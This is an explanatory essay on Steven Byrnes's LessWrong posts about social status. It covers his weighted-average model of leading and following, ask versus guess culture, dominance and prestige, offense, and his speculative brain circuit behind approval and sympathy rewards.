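# Steven Byrnes on social status: the two "Social status" posts and the reward theory behind them

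## The two posts and the idea of leading and following

Social status is a person's standing among the people around them. It affects who speaks, who listens, and who gives way when two people want different things. Writers on the subject often distinguish dominance, which is based on other people's fear, from prestige, which is based on their admiration.

Steven Byrnes studies the brain to help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI is a future AI with abilities as broad as a person's. On 5 March 2024, Byrnes published two essays about status on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. *Social status part 1/2* covers small everyday negotiations, such as where to eat or when to change the subject. *Social status part 2/2* adds people's feelings about the negotiation itself and defines status.

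Byrnes mostly writes about neuroscience, but these two posts contain almost none. He explains why in a footnote to *Social status part 1/2*. He wants to find the brain mechanisms behind status behavior, as part of a larger project on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to want what their designers intend), but he saw no hope of explaining a behavior he could not yet describe. The posts therefore focus on description, drawing on invented scenes, other people's blog posts, some animal examples and his own experience. He reports no experiments, and he worries that his method leaves him open to the "typical mind fallacy", the mistake of assuming that other people's minds work like one's own.

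### The attempt of December 2023

The March posts were Byrnes's second attempt to explain social status. The first, dated 15 December 2023 on LessWrong's *Social Status* topic page, was part of a series on "valence", his term for the signal by which a brain marks a thought as good and worth acting on, or as bad. In it, Byrnes proposed that status is fundamentally a matter of valence. On this account, Tom Hanks has high status because nearly everyone responds well to the thought of him, and everyone knows it.

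Byrnes dropped this theory within weeks. Both March posts thank Rafael Harth for criticism of the first attempt, which Byrnes found so compelling that he more or less started from scratch. Comments under the December post suggest what was wrong. One reader argued that powerful people keep their high status even among those who dislike them, so a Republican who cannot stand Barack Obama still recognizes Obama's status. The reader also described a humble, helpful student whom the whole class likes but nobody regards as high-status. These cases are quite damaging to the theory because they separate status from being liked. Byrnes's March definition avoids the problem because it concerns how far a person can get their way without resistance, whatever others feel.

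On 10 June 2024 Byrnes replaced the December post with *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, which treats warm feelings toward a person as one ingredient of status behavior and no longer as status itself. He has since retracted parts of that post too. In a June 2026 note at the top, he says that very little of it still seems worth reading and refers readers to two posts from November 2025, *Social drives 1* and its sequel. In the March 2024 posts, he refers to the valence series for the mechanism that leads admirers to share their idol's tastes, but he has since given up a good part of that mechanism. The model of leading and following does not depend on it.

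### Reward, innate drives and desires

Byrnes bases his writing about behavior on a model of the brain that he laid out in his 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. In this model, one part of the brain, including the cortex and striatum, learns during a person's lifetime. Another part, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome builds. Byrnes calls this second part the "Steering Subsystem" because it issues the reward that trains the learning part.

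Byrnes uses "reward" to mean a positive or negative signal inside the brain. Eating cheese sets off reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward, as *Social drives 1* explains. An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that produces these signals, and Byrnes thinks humans probably have dozens. A desire is a learned idea that a person has come to want for its own sake because it was active just before a reward arrived. Byrnes's examples are world peace and a nap. If the idea stops predicting reward, the desire fades.

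It is often hard to tell from behavior alone whether an innate drive or learning is at work. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes points out that people keep away from cliff edges for two independent reasons, an innate reaction and a learned understanding of what a fall would do. People avoid loaded guns only because they have learned about guns. Many people shrink from large spiders they know are harmless, because of an innate drive that acts against what they have learned. Similarly, a child might seek status because the genome makes it rewarding, or because the child keeps learning from experience that people with status get what they want.

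### What it means to lead

Byrnes starts with a simple case in which two people, Alice and Beth, want different things. Each has object-level preferences, which are preferences about the situation itself, such as whether to eat pizza or sushi, or which topic to discuss. These exclude wishes about how the interaction should go, such as a wish to seem polite or confident, which Byrnes leaves for the second post.

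Alice is "mostly leading", and Beth "mostly following", when Alice's object-level preferences predict what happens better than Beth's do. *Social status part 1/2* describes Alice as tending to say whatever occurs to her. Beth tends to hold back unless the conversation leaves a clear gap or she feels sure that Alice would want to hear what she has to say, though she occasionally butts in when she wants something unusually strongly. Beth also watches Alice closely, trying to work out what she wants and fit in with it. Alice may take up more room, and Beth may keep out of the way.

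Animals do much the same. Byrnes imagines two pet hens, Nugget and Speckles, that want to eat from the same pile of grain. Nugget leads, so she walks to the middle of the pile and eats. Speckles is just as hungry but waits, or pecks at the edge.

The definition covers only what people do, so it fits both a terrified employee who follows a short-tempered boss and a teenage fan who follows a pop star, despite their different motives. The first is an example of dominance and the second of prestige. Byrnes says he had long thought of these as two mostly unrelated topics, but came to see leading and following as what they have in common.

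He took the idea from *Making yourself small*, a March 2018 LessWrong post by a writer named Helen, who had learned it from horse training. Her first example is a video of a goat confronting a bull. The bull could flatten the goat, but the goat rears up, stands firm and "makes himself big", and the bull cannot bring itself to go on. In another clip, a trainer turns away from a troubled mare, moves slowly and avoids eye contact, and the mare comes closer. Helen's main point was that people confuse making oneself big or small with status. Status is the power a person has and the attention they can expect, while making oneself big or small concerns how much of that power and attention they are using or demanding right now.

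Byrnes switched to the terms "leading" and "following" mainly because "making yourself small" sounds deliberate. Someone can also end up following because the other person ignores and steamrolls them, despite their best efforts to be heard.

### The weighted average

To make the idea more exact, Byrnes gives each person a utility function, a set of numbers for how much the person wants each possible outcome. The unit is the "util". The two then act as if they were choosing whatever has the highest weighted average of their utilities, and the weights are the shares in which they lead. If *w* is Alice's share, the score of any option is

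*w* × (Alice's utility) + (1 − *w*) × (Beth's utility).

At *w* = 100%, Beth's wishes make no difference. At 50%, the two are peers. Byrnes puts a boss and a junior employee in a fairly hierarchical firm at about 90% and 10%. The boss decides nearly everything, but if the employee cares strongly about one deadline and gingerly says so, the boss may well give way.

In the worked example, Alice and Beth have to order food for a meeting. Alice slightly prefers sushi, and Beth prefers pizza rather more strongly.

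| | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's utility | 3 | 4 |
| Beth's utility | 5 | 2 |
| Score if Alice leads 50% | 4 | 3 |
| Score if Alice leads 75% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Score if Alice leads 90% | 3.2 | 3.8 |

If Alice and Beth are peers, they order pizza. Alice mentions that some of the guests had pizza yesterday but says pizza would surely be fine. Beth says a little more firmly that pizza really seems right for this kind of meeting, and they go with her stronger preference. If Alice is the boss and Beth is an intern, they order sushi. Beth wants pizza just as much as before, but she says so so tentatively that they go with Alice's mild preference.

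Byrnes's own table has only the 50% and 90% cases. The 75% row comes from a further calculation of where the choice flips. Pizza scores 5 − 2*w* and sushi scores 2 + 2*w*, so sushi wins once *w* passes 75%. Beth stands to gain 3 utils from pizza and Alice only 1 from sushi, so Alice needs more than three times Beth's weight to get her choice. The person who leads can therefore still lose a decision, as Alice does at 60%, when they eat pizza. This means Byrnes's definition in terms of prediction has to refer to a series of decisions, since a single one may depend on how much each person happens to care.

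The shares add up to 100% by construction, so Alice can lead more only if Beth leads less. Byrnes thinks this is part of why people call status zero-sum, though he notes that "constant-sum" would be the correct term. He admits an exception, which he considers rare: two people can both be so anxious to defer that they do something neither wanted, each thinking they are going along with the other. Neither person's preferences predict the outcome in that case, so the shares no longer add up to 100%.

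Byrnes calls this model a gross oversimplification. He suspects that a better foundation exists and sketches one in a footnote. Each person's all-things-considered preferences might consist of their own object-level preferences plus some multiple of what they believe the other person wants. The multiple could be large because of admiration or fear. In that case, when Alice states a wish, she is asking Beth either to care more about Alice's wishes or to correct a mistaken idea of how strong this one is. This model is arguably more interesting because it gives the weights a psychological source, but Byrnes leaves the details for readers to work out.

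### Whether the average makes sense

Economists and decision theorists will object that the numbers can't be used this way. A utility function records how one person ranks and trades off outcomes. Multiplying all of Alice's numbers by a thousand wouldn't change her preferences or the choices she would make on her own, but it would change the average. With Alice at 3,000 for pizza and 4,000 for sushi, and Beth still at 5 and 2, the two would order sushi in the peer case as well as in the boss case. They would order it even if Alice's numbers had a weight of less than one percent, so Beth would have almost no say.

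Byrnes anticipates the objection and gives two replies, and he relies on the one that appeals to ordinary speech. People say things like "Alice wants this much more than Beth wants that", and others understand them. In the original table Beth wants pizza more than Alice wants sushi, by 3 utils to 1. After the rescaling Alice's margin is 1,000 utils, which describes a different situation where she is desperate for sushi. Byrnes argues that human minds are similar enough that we should describe them with utility functions of similar size, so the choice of scale is not arbitrary. He concedes that such comparisons are approximate. This seems good enough for a model of everyday behavior, since people evidently make these comparisons when they decide whose turn it is to give in.

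The other reply is for readers who reject all comparison between people. Byrnes grants that, on their view, the share in which someone leads has no absolute meaning. Suppose Alice's numbers triple while her share falls from 50% to 25%. Pizza now scores 6 and sushi 4.5, the same ratio as 4 to 3, so no observer could tell the two descriptions apart. But Byrnes says that *changes* in leading would still mean something, and he offers a story to show it.

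Every day for a month, a bully named Bud has demanded Ned's lunch money, and Ned has handed it over. Today Ned refuses, shaking and apologizing. In one version, he refuses because he is extremely hungry today. In the other, he has decided to start standing up for himself, even at the risk of a beating. He says the same words and trembles the same way in both. But if Bud had mocked Ned's freckles instead, the hungry Ned would have put up with it as usual, while the determined Ned would have pushed back. Only the determination is a change in leading, because it changes how much all of Ned's wishes count against Bud's, whereas hunger changes one entry in Ned's utility function.

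The freckles test is good, but it still requires a comparison. If Ned woke up caring twice as much about everything, he would also push back on everything, and the weighted average would shift exactly as if he had decided to lead more. To rule this out, Byrnes's claim that changes in leading are well defined has to assume that we can compare the strength of Ned's desires today with their strength yesterday. That is a much milder assumption than being able to compare Ned's desires with Bud's, and few people would reject it.

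A reader of *Social status part 1/2* suggested a tidier approach, in which each person nudges the group's decision by a fixed small amount and the direction of the nudge is treated as that person's utility function. This removes the arbitrary scale, but when there are only two options, it also removes the strength of each person's preference. Alice's nudge toward sushi would be as large as Beth's nudge toward pizza, so the peer case would end in a tie.

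If we accept the strict view anyway, the main thing we lose is the idea that 50% means two people are meeting as equals. It might describe a king and a peasant. This isn't a serious problem for Byrnes, because little in the two posts depends on the halfway mark. He is mostly interested in claims like "Alice wants Beth to lead less".

### Conflict and compromise

Another reader liked the models but was annoyed that they presuppose conflict. The post had nothing, the reader complained, on how people combine their wishes into something that suits everyone, and "the zero-sum fallacy gives me a headache." The complaint was about an example in which one friend wants to talk only about trains and the other only about dinosaurs, so that they cannot both have their way. (Someone else in the comments proposed that they discuss the best way to move dinosaurs by train.)

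Byrnes replied that the post does mention compromise. In the paragraph right after the trains and dinosaurs example, he wrote that the friends might alternate between the topics, find a different one, or go and watch television. He finds it obvious that friends look for solutions that please both, and that some difference usually remains. He wrote about that remaining difference because he had something to say about it, and did not mean to suggest that people are out to get each other.

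He also suspected that the complaint was an example of what the post describes. Suppose one friend would very slightly prefer to keep talking about sports, and the other would very slightly prefer to tell a funny story from work. Both will act as if there were no difference. Mentioning it would be rude, because people would take the remark to mean that the difference is serious and threatens the friendship. Byrnes thinks an essay that discusses such differences openly strikes some readers as hostile for the same reason.

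That may well be true of some readers, but it does not answer the part of the complaint that concerns the model. The weighted average can accommodate solutions that suit both sides. If we add a third restaurant that Alice rates at 4 and Beth at 5, it beats pizza and sushi at every split between 0 and 100%, so who leads no longer matters. Byrnes says something similar about people who share a goal, such as a successful client presentation. Ideally they want the same outcome, and their disagreements about how to reach it need not be zero-sum. But the model takes the list of options as given. It does not explain how Alice and Beth would come to think of the third restaurant, and coming up with new options is a large part of how friends negotiate.

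## From indirect requests to status, dominance and prestige

### Pushiness

Alice and Beth can only weigh their wishes against each other if each can tell how much the other cares. People rarely say this outright, but their wording and tone show it. Byrnes calls this outward sign "pushiness". In *Social status part 1/2*, he describes a map from how much a person wants something to how pushy they are. Pushiness rises with desire, and the leader's map is higher, so if Alice leads and both women want their own choice of restaurant equally badly, Alice will sound more insistent than Beth.

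Either person can create this difference. Alice may raise her own map by acting bossy or confident, or Beth may lower hers by being tentative and eager to please. Byrnes expects an admirer to lower her own map first. When someone leads by intimidation, the leader probably raises their map first, and the other person then lowers theirs.

The map varies from person to person and can change from one day to the next, so Ned's trembling refusal could mean either hunger or new determination. To judge how much someone wants something, a listener has to know how forcefully that person normally speaks.

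### Ask culture and guess culture

Alice leads as long as her map is higher than Beth's, whether both maps are high, so that everyone speaks bluntly, or both are low, so that everyone hints. Byrnes uses this to explain "ask culture" and "guess culture", terms that apparently come from a 2007 comment on the forum MetaFilter. In ask culture, people may request almost any favor, and others may refuse it. In guess culture, people should work out whether a request is appropriate before making it, and others will think them rude if they guess wrong. Byrnes thinks the two cultures attach different levels of pushiness to the same desire.

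If two people assume different conventions, one of them can end up leading by accident. Byrnes takes an example from *The Culture Map* (2014), Erin Meyer's book about working across cultures. Mr. Díaz, a Spanish boss, asked his Chinese employee Mr. Chen to help host a client visit on a Sunday. Mr. Chen said he thought he could, then added that Sunday was important because it was his daughter's birthday. Mr. Díaz said he hoped they would all enjoy the birthday, and Mr. Chen thanked him for his understanding. Mr. Díaz was sure that Mr. Chen was coming, but Mr. Chen was sure he had made it clear that he absolutely could not.

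Byrnes imagines Mr. Chen protesting that he did ask for the day off, and that anyone from his own culture would have understood. If so, people in guess cultures do ask, but with smaller signals, and outsiders who miss the signals call it guessing. People in ask cultures rely on unstated conventions too. "I wish you would leave" is literally a report of the speaker's feelings, but almost everyone hears a demand.

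Meyer treats directness in criticism separately, and Byrnes agrees with her. As he reads the book, people in France, Israel and Russia ask for favors fairly indirectly but are among the bluntest critics, and Americans are the other way round. In one of Meyer's stories, an American boss kept trying to tell a French employee that she was doing badly, but she heard gushing praise. Byrnes thinks the two scales differ because harsh criticism sounds like blame, whereas too much leading sounds like belittlement. For example, a parent can lead a toddler all day without thinking any worse of the child.

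### The arms race

Byrnes compares conversation to a tug-of-war to explain how a group comes to be blunt or indirect. Suppose Alice and Beth each want to lead 60% of an interaction. Their shares add up to 120%, so each has to be a little pushier than the other to get what she wants, and both grow blunter. If each wants only 40%, the total is 80%, so each tries to be less pushy than the other, and both hint more. In general, speech moves toward ask culture when the shares they want add up to more than 100%, and toward guess culture when they add up to less.

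His example of the first case is a group of fraternity brothers shouting over each other about which movie to watch. A single conversation won't stray far from the local norm, since nobody wants to seem weird, but small deviations in the same direction, over millions of conversations, can shift the norm. The shift stops when blunt speakers run out of emphatic words and get tired of raising their voices, or when indirect speakers find that people miss their hints too often and they have to repeat themselves a little more plainly.

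Byrnes suspects that most cultures drift toward hinting, because someone who leads too much may hurt people's feelings and get a reputation as a jerk, while someone who leads too little usually loses less. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, took a compatible view in a comment on Duncan Sabien's *Obligated to Respond* (2025), an essay on the same two cultures. Dai called ask culture "kind of a fantastical achievement in human history", given how much people attend to social consequences.

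This raises the question of why blunt cultures exist at all. Meyer ranks 26 countries by directness, based on her experience as a consultant, with the United States as the most direct and East Asian countries among the least. She argues that people with a long shared history can understand each other's very faint hints, whereas in a country with many immigrants and non-native speakers, much plainer hints can be misunderstood. Byrnes finds this persuasive and adds that East Asians generally treat pushiness as a more serious mistake than Americans do, though he worries about generalizing about cultures he has no experience of.

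The account is plausible, but it depends on two quantities that Byrnes doesn't measure: the harm of seeming pushy and the risk of misunderstanding. Siblings share far more history than strangers, so they could understand fainter hints, yet they are often much blunter with each other. Byrnes could reply that seeming pushy does little harm between siblings. That may be right, but a model that can explain either outcome by adjusting these quantities is hard to test.

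### Hints and deniability

A rival explanation is that people hint so that they can later deny having asked for anything. Byrnes discusses an example in the style of the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote about indirect speech with Martin Nowak and James Lee in 2008. Someone wants to bribe an official who may be corrupt. The safest opening is a remark that leaves the official only about 55% confident that it was an offer. If the official doesn't react badly, the next remark can raise the official's confidence to 70%.

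Byrnes accepts this explanation for bribes but thinks deniability is rarely the main reason for hinting. Mr. Chen wanted his boss to understand him and believed he had been clear. People in ask cultures also use deniability. If Beth says "I had pizza yesterday, but I'm happy to have it again", an American might wonder whether she minds, but everyone in a guess culture would know she would rather not have pizza.

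One reader replied that the speaker may want to leave someone other than the listener in doubt. A traveler may want a customs officer to understand an offer while the officer's superiors, if they are listening, have nothing to act on. Someone flirting in a bar may want to be able to tell friends afterwards that it was only a compliment about a shirt. Another reader had similarly concluded that when people deceive someone with technically true statements, the victim is just as angry but finds it harder to convince third parties. Byrnes largely agreed with the second reader.

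The reply exposes a gap in his argument. He had written that deniability isn't plausible if the listener isn't really uncertain, which overlooks everyone outside the conversation. His own second post has a good example. A manager hints that her staff should work late, and they understand her completely. They wish she would demand it outright, because then they could report her to a chief executive who favors work-life balance. But the reply doesn't show that guess culture as a whole exists for the sake of deniability, since Mr. Chen had nothing to hide from anybody.

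### Six reasons to lead or follow

So far Alice and Beth have cared only about things like food and days off. People also notice who is leading and have wishes about that. In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes gives six kinds of reason for wanting to lead or follow:

- People who lead get what they want, whatever it is. They choose the restaurant when they are hungry and the topic when they are curious.
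- There may be an innate drive at work. Byrnes doubts that people have one for leading as such, and suspects drives to feel liked and to feel feared instead.
- One person may know more. A tourist in a dangerous country mentions a nice-looking river only tentatively, because the guide may know that it is full of piranhas.
- People tend to want what someone they admire wants, and to reject what someone they despise wants. A 13-year-old working on a presentation about ancient Assyria turns down a red background because the least popular girl in the class suggested it.
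- Leading brings blame or credit. A nervous factory worker is relieved when a colleague takes charge of getting an expensive machine through a narrow doorway. Two employees may both hurry to recommend a restaurant to the visiting chief executive.
- People respond to the other person's wish to lead or follow. Beth might give way to Alice out of fear or compassion, or resist her out of spite.

The first reason gives everyone some motive to lead more, so the other reasons have to explain why people so often hold back. Byrnes guesses that shy people find guilt, blame and other people's anger so unpleasant that they avoid even a small risk of them, rather than having an innate aversion to leading. He bases this largely on his own case, and says that in the factory he would probably let a colleague lead even if the colleague knew somewhat less than he did about moving the machine.

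### What status is

Byrnes defines status as a tacit shared understanding of how much a person can lead in a given context without meeting resistance. Leading is what the person does at the moment. High status and leading usually go together, but he illustrates all four combinations of high or low status with leading or not leading, based on the scheme in Helen's *Making yourself small*.

| | Tries to lead | Tries to follow |
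|---|---|---|
| High status | A confident leader | A good therapist who gives the client plenty of room |
| Low status | A bullied nerd who stands up to the bully, trembling | The same nerd, cowering |

Helen's own examples include Neville Longbottom, the timid boy in the Harry Potter books, who tries to stop his friends from leaving their common room. He fails, which Helen says often happens to people who claim more space than their status allows. To illustrate high status combined with following, she describes a respected mentor who speaks slowly, leaves long silences and often looks away, so that mentees begin to share half-formed plans and worries.

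In practice the signs are hard to separate. A commenter on *Making yourself small* suggests that holding one's head high mostly shows status but also makes a person a little bigger, because showing power is close to threatening to use it.

A later reviewer of *Social status part 1/2* liked the essay but was not convinced that leading and following should replace Helen's big and small. The therapist example shows why one might hesitate. She wants the client to talk, and the client does, so her wishes predict what happens rather well. By Byrnes's definition, she seems to be leading. He can avoid this result by classing her wish as one about how the interaction should go, since his definition excludes such wishes. But then we have to decide which wishes count before we can say who is leading, and in a conversation that isn't always obvious.

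### Dominance and prestige

Byrnes distinguishes dominance from prestige by what the follower wants. In a typical case of dominance, Alice and Beth both want to lead, and Beth follows because she is afraid of offending Alice. In a typical case of prestige, Beth wants Alice to lead because she likes or admires her, and Alice may not want to lead.

The distinction comes from dual strategies theory in psychology, which holds that people gain influence either because they can harm others and are feared, or because they can help others and are respected.

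Some psychologists regard either dominance or prestige as necessary for leadership. Byrnes treats them as two caricatures of common situations and thinks many interactions match neither. One of his examples is an employee who flatters the boss to win favors. The employee doesn't admire the boss, so this isn't prestige. The employee would rather have their own way, as in dominance, but acts out of hope for a reward, not fear. Dual strategies theory associates prestige with both offering benefits and inspiring respect, and this boss does only the first. A defender of the theory could count this as fear of losing a promotion only by stretching "fear" to cover almost any incentive. The factory worker who wants to avoid blame is an even clearer exception, since the colleague who takes over need not be frightening or admirable.

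Byrnes also rejects the idea that status is a ladder, or a pecking order, where people fight over who stands higher. Suppose a boss expects to lead 90% and an employee seeks 20%. Both agree that the boss ranks far above the employee, so if status were a ladder, they would have nothing to fight about. But their shares add up to 110%, and the boss may well find the employee presumptuous. Byrnes gives another example, in which most people would side with the person who wants the larger share. A mother gingerly mentions that she would like her 30-year-old daughter to break up with a girlfriend. The mother is asking for perhaps 10% of the decision, but the daughter feels entitled to all of it and snaps at her.

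Even hens may not have a strictly linear pecking order. Byrnes found a poultry keeper on Reddit who reported that three hens often peck each other in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. This is only an anecdote, and Byrnes offers it as an amusing one.

Admiration also comes in degrees. A king who trusts an advisor may let him lead 5% of the time, instead of the 0.1% a servant would get. The king wouldn't say he admires the advisor, but he wants to know what the advisor thinks and lets it sway him a little. Byrnes excludes kinds of liking that involve no interest in the other person's wishes, such as purely sexual attraction.

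### Offense

Byrnes says people take offense when someone lets them lead less than they want and expect, regardless of the absolute amount. Someone who expected to lead 80% and gets 60% may be offended, and so may someone who expected 30% and gets 10%. He likens his account to Wei Dai's *The Nature of Offense* (2009). The page for LessWrong's *Offense* topic, which links to Dai's essay, states the hypothesis that people feel offended when they perceive an attempt to gain status.

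An offended person usually becomes pushier, often only slightly. If Beth keeps borrowing Alice's clothes, Alice may ask whether Beth happens to know where the red blouse was last night. Byrnes regards this sort of passive aggression as a way to push just hard enough, since an open demand could make Alice look like a jerk. It annoys Beth because she could more easily complain about Alice to others if Alice lost her temper.

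One reader objected that offense is more about status than about leading. People take offense when they learn that someone insulted them behind their back, or insulted their country, even though they never interacted with that person. On this view, refusing to follow someone offends them by implying that their status is lower than they thought.

The objection seems right, and it requires only a small change to the theory. Status is a shared understanding, and gossip can change it before the victim next meets the people who heard it. Byrnes suggests that people may resent someone who leads in another setting because that person could start leading in dealings with them too. Insults to a country are harder to explain this way, since they may not affect how much anyone can lead.

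### How dominance settles

When status rests on dominance, Byrnes treats it as a game theory problem of the kind the economist Thomas Schelling studied in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Alice and Beth both gain from expecting the same split of who leads, because otherwise they fight. Any split from 0 to 100% is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person can do better by changing only her own behavior. For example, if both expect Alice to lead 80% and Beth 20%, Beth starts a fight by claiming 30% and gives up part of her share by claiming 10%.

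They can't settle on a split through honest discussion either, because each prefers a different one and has a reason to bluff, so it has to be settled some other way. Byrnes thinks many animals have evolved instincts for judging whether a rival would win a fight, and that similar instincts in humans are a big part of why tall people tend to earn more and do well in politics. He isn't sure how this works in the brain. People who know each other well have usually settled on a split through past encounters and threats, and may find it hard to change without a big fight.

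Strangers rely on cultural norms and on their past relationships with other people. Byrnes says that if he sat next to Kim Kardashian on a plane, he would be unusually deferential, although he doesn't admire her and has nothing to gain from her. He would expect her to feel entitled to lead, as he thinks celebrities normally do with other people, and he would want to avoid drama. This shared expectation accounts for nearly all of his deference. Game theory explains why the arrangement is stable, but not why it favors Kardashian, which only the norms and past relationships can explain.

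### Prestige as a currency for favors

Prestige gives people a reason to do each other favors. If Alice helps Beth, Beth likes or admires her slightly more. Beth then wants more of what Alice wants, which makes her more likely to help Alice later. Biologists call an exchange of favors between unrelated individuals "reciprocal altruism". In this version, nobody has to track who owes what. Byrnes thinks this process is a large part of the explanation for reciprocal altruism, though not all of it, and suspects that it arises as a by-product of more basic mechanisms.

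This explains why friends in a restaurant sometimes fight to pay the bill. Each would prefer to keep their money, but each also wants the others' admiration, and paying can win it. Byrnes compares them to Arabian babblers, birds that apparently compete to guard the nest and even force food down each other's throats.

By paying, Alice saves Beth money but takes away Beth's chance to be generous. To be as kind as possible, Alice should pay and present it as a favor Beth is doing her, perhaps by saying it would be an honor to buy the meal. This makes Alice look even better, and Byrnes admits he finds this confusing. He has heard that hunters in some hunter-gatherer groups play down their skill and the quality of the meat they bring back, and he thinks they have a similar motive.

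The comparison with money is imperfect. A reader giving advice on how to manage status pointed out that people can't transfer it and that it fades, so there is little point in hoarding it. People can also earn status insincerely, as the flattering employee shows. If the flattery works, the boss comes to like the employee and listens to them more, so the employee gains a little prestige with the boss by acting as a follower.

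One reader liked both posts but wanted more on what people ordinarily mean by status, such as how wealth and income affect it, how old money differs from new, and why people pay so much for status symbols. Byrnes's account could cover some of this. If strangers can treat fame as a cue for who should lead, they can treat an expensive watch the same way. But he doesn't explain why some objects become status symbols and others don't, or why this varies between cultures. Another reader thought the posts neglected friends and allies, and argued that making them is a game in which everyone can gain status. That would be harder to add because the model divides leadership between two people, and friends outside the pair can affect the split, as when Beth gets away with claiming 30% from Alice because three friends are backing her.

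## The reward that Byrnes thinks drives status-seeking

In *Social status part 2/2* Byrnes left open how the drives to feel liked or admired and to feel feared might work in the brain. Writers in evolutionary psychology often notice that people copy the successful and infer an innate drive to do so, and he is wary of that inference. The genome can't easily build such a drive, because each person learns what success is during their own lifetime and the brain stores the idea as a pattern without a label. Similarly, if Jun tells someone that Xiu finds them cute, it feels very different from hearing that Fang does, but the hypothalamus has no innate list of names. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. It had puzzled him since 2019, and he wanted an answer before he would claim to understand any social drive.

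### Is the wish to be liked innate?

In *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes argues that the wish to be liked is innate, rather than something children everywhere learn because good things happen when people like them. He says that the wish appears early and reliably, that people differ a lot in how strongly they feel it, and that they generally can't stop caring even when being liked brings them no other benefit.

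The early start is weak evidence, because babies depend on adults' goodwill from birth and so have plenty of chances to learn. Byrnes also cites no studies of infants. Persistence is better evidence, since a learned desire should fade once it stops predicting reward. It would be odd if a habit learned when approval brought rewards never faded, because adults quickly drop other childhood habits when their situation changes.

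Byrnes also argues from the behavior of sociopaths that most people want admiration for its own sake. The psychologist Martha Stout, who spent almost 25 years listening to patients describe the sociopaths in their lives, regards the "pity play" as the best clue to whom not to trust. One of her examples is a husband who beats his wife and then sits at the kitchen table moaning that he is a poor wretch who cannot control himself. Byrnes thinks pity is an effective way to extract favors, but that most people avoid it because they would rather be admired. If they wanted admiration only for the favors it brings, they should settle for pity as readily as sociopaths do. The argument relies on Stout's clinical impressions and on two acquaintances whom Byrnes believes to be sociopaths. Sociopaths also feel little guilt about manipulating people, which might be enough to explain why they seek pity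 more readily than others do.

In May 2025 Byrnes added an argument based on how he thinks the brain learns. A person can want something as a step toward a goal they have in mind, like someone going upstairs to get a sweater. Otherwise, they want it only if a reward has kept following it within a second or so. People enjoy compliments without thinking about the long-term benefits of status, so he concludes that a compliment must trigger a reward almost at once.

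This theory of learning implies that something about compliments is innately rewarding, but it need not be approval. Compliments usually come with a smile and a warm voice, and an innate response to signs of another person's pleasure would fit the argument just as well. Byrnes had already proposed something very close to that.

### How the circuit would work

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (November 2024), Byrnes describes a "compassion / spite circuit" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. He says he becomes less confident as the essay goes on, and he considers the circuit speculative and oversimplified at best.

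The process starts with detectors in the brainstem that respond to a face, a human voice or a person's gait. They are crude, like the detector that makes people jump at a skittering spider but also fires at centipedes. When one of the detectors for people fires, it switches on a signal indicating that one is thinking of another person.

Learned predictors extend this signal to people who aren't there. A predictor is a small learning circuit, often in the amygdala, that learns which thoughts accompany an innate reaction and then starts to trigger the reaction by itself. That is why people get nervous when they hear there is a spider behind them. Similarly, thinking of an absent friend can trigger the same signal as seeing the friend's face.

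The next step is newer and less certain. Suppose Beth notices her boss, Zoe. Beth's attention jumps to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body. The part of Beth's cortex that represents feelings normally has to match what her body is doing, but during this moment it can settle on whatever feeling fits her other thoughts, which are about Zoe. If Zoe looks stressed, Beth's idea of stress becomes active, and so does a predictor that learned from Beth's own stress. Because the signal for another person is active at the same time, the circuit can respond to the stress as Zoe's.

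If the predictor learned during the gap, it would soon stop responding, because Beth's body stays calm when Zoe is stressed. Byrnes therefore proposes that it learns only while Beth is paying attention to her own body. Beth also has a separate predictor for how Zoe makes *her* feel, so she can be nervous around a cheerful Zoe without mistaking her own nervousness for Zoe's.

All this is much briefer than what people usually call empathy, and Beth may not notice it. It also works only for feelings. The hypothalamus has innate signals for things like pain and arousal but none for objects such as saxophones, so it couldn't use a simulation of what Zoe is looking at.

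The reward itself depends on how pleased the other person seems, whether Beth's brain has them down as a friend or an enemy, and how high the stakes feel. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, but it comes to roughly

reward = (friend or enemy) × (felt stakes) × (the other person's apparent pleasure).

The first term is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, so a friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad. The second is a brief jump in physiological arousal, the bodily alertness that widens the pupils. Byrnes compares a neighbor with a boss. A person may feel equally warm toward both, but the boss can affect their life more. If talking to the boss feels three times as high-stakes, the same smile or frown from the boss brings three times the reward or penalty. Multiplying the two terms is only an approximation, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can also be unpleasant in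 itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

Before adopting the stakes term, Byrnes thought that people want admiration from someone in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks this desire depends mostly on how important the person feels to them, as long as they don't see the person as an enemy. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but cared very little about being admired by a four-year-old who idolized him.

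### Why eye contact matters

So far the circuit explains why Beth would want Zoe to be happy. It has no separate component for wanting Zoe to be happy *with Beth*, and Byrnes argues that it doesn't need one. Eye contact sets off the detectors more strongly than almost anything else, and when Zoe looks Beth in the eye, she is almost certainly thinking about Beth. The same is true when Zoe turns to face her or walks up and says "hey". The circuit therefore tends to fire most strongly when Zoe's feelings are about Beth, so Beth learns to want Zoe's good opinion.

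The theory implies that people whose circuit responds mainly to direct attention should care more about admiration than about others' welfare, while people whose circuit also responds strongly to a voice in the distance should lean toward compassion. Byrnes predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, who he thinks have low arousal, will care more about status relative to compassion. He says he hasn't checked this, and that other factors may well outweigh the effect. Many autistic people seem to him to have a weak desire for admiration but fairly typical compassion. His explanation is that eye contact overwhelms them, so they avoid the moments that would train the desire.

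### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Social drives 1* Byrnes sorts the occasions when the circuit fires into four groups.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: I want them happy | Approval Reward: I want them pleased with me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

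These names refer to loose clusters of situations, and all four rewards come from the same circuit. Byrnes no longer speaks of a separate drive to feel liked or admired, because he thinks Approval Reward produces that wish along with several others.

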